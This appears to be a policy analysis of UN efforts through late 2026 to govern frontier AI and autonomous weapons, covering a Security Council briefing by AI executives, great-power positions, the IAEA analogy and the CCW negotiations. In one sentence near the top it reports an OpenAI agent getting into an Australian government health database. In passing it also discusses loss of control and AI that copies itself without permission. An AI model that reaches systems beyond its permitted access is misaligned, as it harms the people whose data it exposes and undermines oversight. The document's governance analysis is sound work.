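France convened the fourth meeting on 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, and that the subject therefore falls within the Council's remit. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics.

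The briefers were Bengio and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also invited, but neither gave a briefing. The table draws mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Briefer | Main requests | On incidents |
|---|---|---|
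| Bengio | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design; licences for frontier AI | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do and how risky it is | Fast, accurate reporting, and secure channels for sharing new threats |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests for misuse and loss of control | Notification of incidents that matter for global security |
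| Delangue | More open-source AI, to spread capability and control | Mandatory sharing of full records of what an agent did |

All four wanted governments to learn about incidents sooner, but they agreed less on the cause of the danger. Delangue thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI and warned against science-fiction imagery. He would gain from the remedy he proposed because he heads a company built on open-source models. Amodei and Altman warned that humanity might lose control of AI, and both run companies building the systems they warned about.

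Bengio addressed that contradiction by disputing the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. Stanciuc quotes him as telling the Council that "the race is not a law of nature". Bengio argued that the companies could slow down because the race was the product of their own choices. They may be able to do so together, but a company that slows down alone risks handing the lead to a less careful rival. This is the usual argument for a rule that binds everyone. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

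### How the governments answered

The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global governance structure, and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

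He had taken the same position a year earlier, when he "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. By contrast, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* (December 2024), Kariuki thanked the United States on Britain's behalf for its "international leadership" on AI governance, including the first Assembly resolution on AI.

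The United States has stopped leading the UN's work on AI, but it is easy to exaggerate this reversal. The resolution that the Biden administration led was voluntary and created no institution, and the United States had not previously offered to let the UN supervise American companies.

*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, reports the other permanent members' replies. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said each state should choose its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus, which would give every participant a veto.

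Fu asked for international solidarity and equal attention to development and safety. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But when the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures just before the Assembly, neither China nor the United States supported them. As long as the United States refuses UN oversight, China can favour it in principle without having to say which inspections it would accept.

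British foreign secretary Ed Miliband said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that he wanted a single set of global safety standards and intended to pursue them through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. France also wanted common rules but preferred to write them in a different forum.

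That autumn, the United States and China reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. It overlaps with the only subject on which all four briefers had made requests, but the two governments made it outside the UN, so other states have no right under it to be told about an incident. The deal still shows that Washington's objection is to global institutions, and that it will discuss AI safety with its main rival when the subject is specific enough.

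### Guterres and the atomic agency

Guterres first backed an AI agency in June 2023, when he told reporters that he favoured a body inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and that only member states could create it. In the Security Council a month later, he added the civil aviation agency and the UN's climate panel as possible models. The three do different jobs: the IAEA inspects, the aviation agency sets standards and the climate panel reviews research.

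After the Advisory Body declined to recommend an agency, the UN ended up with the mildest option, a panel that reviews research. In September 2025, Guterres gave the Council four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent regulation, reliable information in conflicts and help for poorer countries. He did not include a new agency.

The incidents of 2026 moved Guterres partly back towards his earlier position. On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

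The next day he took the proposal to the Council's fifth meeting, an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Global Issues' *Can conflict resolution keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (2026) lists drones and disinformation among the debate's subjects. Guterres asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and matching safeguards. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports his call for "credible and independent oversight" and for holding AI companies to account like the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. These are many of the functions of an agency, but he did not say who should carry them out. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the one-year deadline will fall to his successor, who can propose a framework but cannot make states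 adopt it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors check the declaration by auditing records, weighing and sampling material, and installing seals and cameras. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA cannot punish a state that breaks its agreement, but its 35-member board can report the state to the Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

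Parts of the IAEA model would transfer to AI. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and most of these are in the United States and China, so inspectors would have few places to visit. Separating technical findings from political punishment would also be useful. The IAEA's offer of help to countries that accept controls would be useful too, because most developing countries want access to AI more than they want rules for it.

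Measurement is a bigger difficulty. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, but AI has no comparable quantity. EU law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations to identify the models that need the most scrutiny, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A chip in a data centre also looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending films. And a finished model is a file, so unlike uranium, it can be copied.

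The analogy is weakest on who accepts inspection. The IAEA's strictest requirements apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the Council's five permanent members, open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency on the same pattern would inspect nearly everyone except the countries with the most advanced AI. To be useful, it would have to start with the United States and China, and either could veto any penalties the Council proposed. Enforcement failed even against a weaker country, North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

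### Red lines by the end of 2026

Some campaigners wanted governments to agree on prohibitions first. Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025, supported by more than 200 prominent signatories and over 70 organisations. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and some senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested red lines such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments.

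Bengio, who also signed the call, promoted it in the Council two days later. He and Ressa now chair the Scientific Panel. They signed before their appointment, and the Panel's rules don't forbid members from having opinions, but a government that dislikes the Panel's findings can use the signatures to question its neutrality.

Governments are about to miss the deadline. On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham was still asking countries to agree on the single principle that people must always keep control of AI systems, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The call may have made prohibitions more familiar, and Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is effectively a red line, though it isn't called one.

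That ban would also be the easiest to agree on, because much of it is already law. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons however people design them. In 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A follow-up on AI could require states to make developers test whether their models could help such groups obtain these weapons. Resolution 1540 is the best evidence that the Council can legislate for the whole world when all five permanent members feel threatened by the same thing, though they do not yet see loss of control over AI as a shared threat.

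### Is the UN the right place?

The UN's strength is its universal membership. A failure of frontier AI could harm countries that had no part in building it, and no smaller group can claim to speak for them. Interest is also growing quickly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

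The Center on International Cooperation is much less confident about the Security Council. Its paper *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI and struggles to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled harm. The Council has also not worked out when AI counts as a threat to peace, a finding it must make before using its binding powers. Because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body, the paper recommends adapting existing arrangements, for example through regular briefings.

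Regular briefings would cost little, and the Scientific Panel could supply them on civilian AI. The researchers also hope, more ambitiously, that repeated debates will gradually turn ideas such as "meaningful human control" into customary international law, which arises when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. This is less convincing for frontier AI, because the paper is mainly about AI in conflict, and the country with the most advanced developers tells the Council that it rejects global governance, which also becomes part of the record.

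Speed is another problem. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, it opened in 1957, and its comprehensive safeguards date from the early 1970s. Guterres's one-year timetable is much faster, but at the rates in the Panel's July report, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would double about twice during that year. A framework would need technical standards that experts can update without reopening the whole agreement.

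Verification may improve with research, and the UN can hire or borrow expertise. Consent is harder to secure, and moving the talks elsewhere does not remove the problem. Britain promises to make AI central to its G20 presidency and to publish its priorities after the group's summit in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G20 has far fewer members than the UN, which should make bargaining easier, but it also works by consensus and excludes most of the developing world. Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain will still need the support of the United States and China.

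## Autonomous weapons and military AI, up to November 2026

UN diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, longer than any other AI subject. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. The diplomats meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. In November 2026 the parties had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

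### A convention that one state can hold up

Most of the CCW's rules about weapons are in five protocols, which states join separately. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon or danger. The most successful is probably the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people, which states agreed on before such weapons were in regular use.

The parties decide everything by consensus, from a new protocol down to the agenda of a meeting. A state that does not intend to join a protocol can therefore stop the others from writing it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. States did add a protocol in 2003, but it covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Routine business is also easily disrupted. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had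 no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a project that monitors disarmament talks.

### From 2013 to a draft text

The parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, and then created the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the Group consists of government delegations and is open to every party.

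In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. The main ones are that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. Nobody in the talks disputes these requirements, but the parties disagree about whether autonomous weapons need additional rules.

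In 2023 the parties told the Group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a list of good practices, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the task. The Group had until the end of 2026 to complete it.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, introduced a draft at its second session of 2024 and revised it until September 2026. Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew during that time. In September 2025, Brazil told the Group on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later over 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, pointed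 out that the 42 included countries with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons.

### What the Group agreed in September 2026

The Group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The elements start with a working definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the previous December, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

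Delegates argued about this definition until the last day, when In den Bosch gave his interpretation for the record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent. He also explained an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets", meaning targets the attack's planners have chosen themselves, such as one formation they have identified. If the planners give the weapon only a category and it selects which members to hit, it still counts as an autonomous weapon.

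These two tests are not fully consistent. Some weapons can select their own targets but can also attack a formation that a crew has selected. The capability test seems to cover such a weapon on every mission, while the exception seems to exclude it on some. In den Bosch told delegates to read the two parts together, which leaves room for disagreement.

The central prohibition covers weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. This mostly applies existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The July draft had four paragraphs of prohibitions, but In den Bosch removed one on 3 September. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations would not accept "shall" in that paragraph because it is treaty language, and that "should" might have weakened states'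 existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

Other weapons would be subject to conditions throughout their life. States would have to test them, including in realistic surroundings, review their legality and keep people accountable for their use. The July draft also required states to make a weapon's operation predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. After the Group adopted the report, In den Bosch summarised the underlying requirement in much vaguer terms, saying that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects.

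The wording on people's role also changed. ThePrint reported that in March the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". By September delegates were referring to "control and human judgment", which no longer makes clear that the control is human. The Group kept a list of measures for exercising both.

Before the Group adopted the report, Türkiye stated that even the paragraphs containing "must" only reflect duties states already have. It added that the text does not require constant human control and that the Group's work should not become the basis for a treaty. A government could therefore accept every element and still maintain that none of them changed its obligations. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights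 Watch was more hopeful, judging that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was enough to start negotiating from.

### What the Red Cross would add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has argued since 2021 for banning both unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The Group's elements largely cover the first ban but, as the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out, leave out the second. The ICRC wants the second ban because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people would not risk hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might start using them and that armed groups or criminals might get hold of them.

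The ICRC also wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects, such as a bridge or a bus, become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, and can become civilian again. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but it had been removed by July 2026.

A loitering munition shows the difference in practice. It is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. In this example, its sensors compare what they detect with a stored profile, and it dives at whatever matches. In the table, "allowed" means only that the rules in that column do not forbid the use. The ordinary laws of war apply in every case.

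| How a crew uses the munition | The Group's elements | The ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| To hit one tank column that the crew has identified | Allowed, and perhaps outside the definition | Allowed if the effects are predictable |
| To search empty desert for tanks for an hour | Allowed if the crew can anticipate and limit the effects | Allowed on the same condition |
| To search a farming town, with a profile that tractors also match | Prohibited, because the crew cannot limit the effects | Prohibited for the same reason |
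| To search a road for buses of a type that has carried troops | No specific ban | Prohibited, because buses are not military by nature |
| To search for the body heat of people | No specific ban | Prohibited in all circumstances |

The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is full of commuters by the time the munition arrives. The sensor can recognise a bus but not who is on board. The Group's elements require the crew to judge in advance whether that risk is acceptable, whereas the ICRC's rule removes that decision from the crew. A limit by category is also easier to check, because an inspector can look at the stored profiles.

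Under the ICRC's proposals, an army that expects to fight a war like the one in Ukraine would have to give up some of the most useful targets. Both sides there carry supplies in ordinary vans and pickup trucks, and many drone strikes are on individual soldiers. The loss of these targets probably explains better than any legal argument why both limits are missing from the Group's elements. The ICRC's ban is also narrower than it sounds. An attack on a tank column could kill the crews without breaching it, because the ban applies only to weapons that are triggered by people.

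### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by turning to the General Assembly, which decides by majority and includes more than 60 states that never joined the CCW. In October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. That December the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked Guterres to report on states' views.

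A year later the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and called informal consultations in New York for May 2025. Delegates discussed subjects that the Geneva talks tend to avoid, including human rights, ethics and the risk that armed groups will acquire the weapons. The organisers took care not to compete with the Geneva talks. According to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, on the Dutch government's Netherlands and You website, the Dutch chair's team briefed delegates on the Group's progress.

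The 2025 resolution referred the matter back to Geneva, asking CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 156 states supported it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions, voted against this one. The committee voted again in October 2026, with 163 states in favour.

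These figures overstate support for a treaty, though campaigners cite them as proof that the world wants one. A vote for a resolution commits a government to very little, and many states that voted yes have never asked for binding rules. When the CCW's parties met in November 2026, nearly 100 spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. That is still a large majority of the parties, and it is a better measure of the support a treaty conference could count on.

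### Military AI other than weapons

Armies also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan supplies, defend networks and recommend targets. Software that recommends a target for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer approves it within seconds. Israel has reportedly used such software in Gaza, so talks limited to autonomous weapons leave a large gap. The civilian bodies the Assembly created in 2025 cannot fill it because their mandate excludes military matters.

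The Netherlands and South Korea led a separate resolution, 79/239, on AI across the whole military domain. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to use, and asked Guterres for a report on the opportunities and risks. In a follow-up resolution in 2025, the Assembly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. Neither resolution proposes a treaty or prohibits anything.

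A 2025 report of the United Nations disarmament committee lists a separate resolution on the risks of building AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. An error could do more harm here than in any other military use of AI. Presidents Biden and Xi made the most important commitment on this use outside the UN in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

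### Six days in November

Governments had stated their positions before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. At a meeting in September, Russia said that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said at the same meeting that another mandate for discussion would not settle the outstanding issues.

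Fifty states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The United States preferred to leave controls to individual states, and Britain did not sign the Irish statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

Countries considered three kinds of proposal during the week. The most popular was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and seven countries wanted to finish within one year. A compromise was to start talks and leave open whether the result would be legally binding. The least ambitious option allowed five years for a non-binding text.

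Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The later bargaining took place behind closed doors, and the fullest account of it is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account is detailed enough to follow the retreat almost hour by hour.

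By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the protocol proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon someone suggested a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. Overnight the majority gave up the word "protocol". Around two in the morning on Saturday, the text was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

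The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and gave themselves until 2028. They did not settle whether the instrument will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed it as a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

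The campaigners are closer to the truth, though they overstate the importance of the word "negotiate". Even if Russia had accepted it, Russia could still have blocked the result in 2028, because the talks would have run by consensus. The bigger loss was the presumption that the work would end in a protocol. Without it, opponents can spend two years discussing whether there should be a treaty instead of openly refusing one. The parties gave the Group a similar task in 2021, when they told it to elaborate measures by consensus. The one real advance is that the Group must now write an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only its elements.

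The United States' share of responsibility for this is harder to judge. Løvold blames both powers for weakening the text, and the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, but in his account the final objections came from Russia. Because Russia was willing to block agreement, the United States did not have to show whether it would have done so alone.

### Inside the CCW or outside it

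The main argument for staying in the CCW is that a treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would leave out most of the states that develop these weapons. Russia calls the CCW the best platform and says that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. Britain calls it "uniquely suited" to the subject and values it for grounding the talks in humanitarian law. Russia has an obvious reason to praise the CCW, since it has a veto there. Still, the September report shows that rivals can agree on a definition and some basic limits, and if the CCW ever produced a protocol, the states that matter most would have helped write it.

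Supporters of a treaty negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) point to landmines and cluster munitions. The CCW produced weak rules on landmines and none on cluster munitions, so willing states wrote their own bans, on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, but many countries destroyed their stocks, and the United States followed much of the landmine ban for years.

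That example is weaker now that several European countries have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined it. The problem is worse for autonomous weapons, because an army that gives them up cannot easily tell whether its neighbour has too. Inspectors can count landmines, but the only difference between a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that doesn't may be a software update.

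The Arms Trade Treaty may be a better model. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in 2013, its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a majority vote within days. The Assembly could likewise open negotiations on autonomous weapons whenever a majority wants them, and states that stay away at first could join later, as China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020.

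Article 8 of the CCW also lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and states outside the convention can attend, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). Nearly 100 of the 128 parties would be enough to call it. Opponents would probably insist that the conference decide by consensus, which would again let any single state block agreement.

Supporters of a treaty could stay in the CCW and write a strict text along the ICRC's lines in New York while the Geneva talks continue to 2028. The prospect of a finished treaty might make Russia and the United States bargain more seriously. If supporters wait for the Geneva talks to fail, armies will have had two more years to buy the weapons and build their tactics around them, and fewer governments will be willing to give them up.
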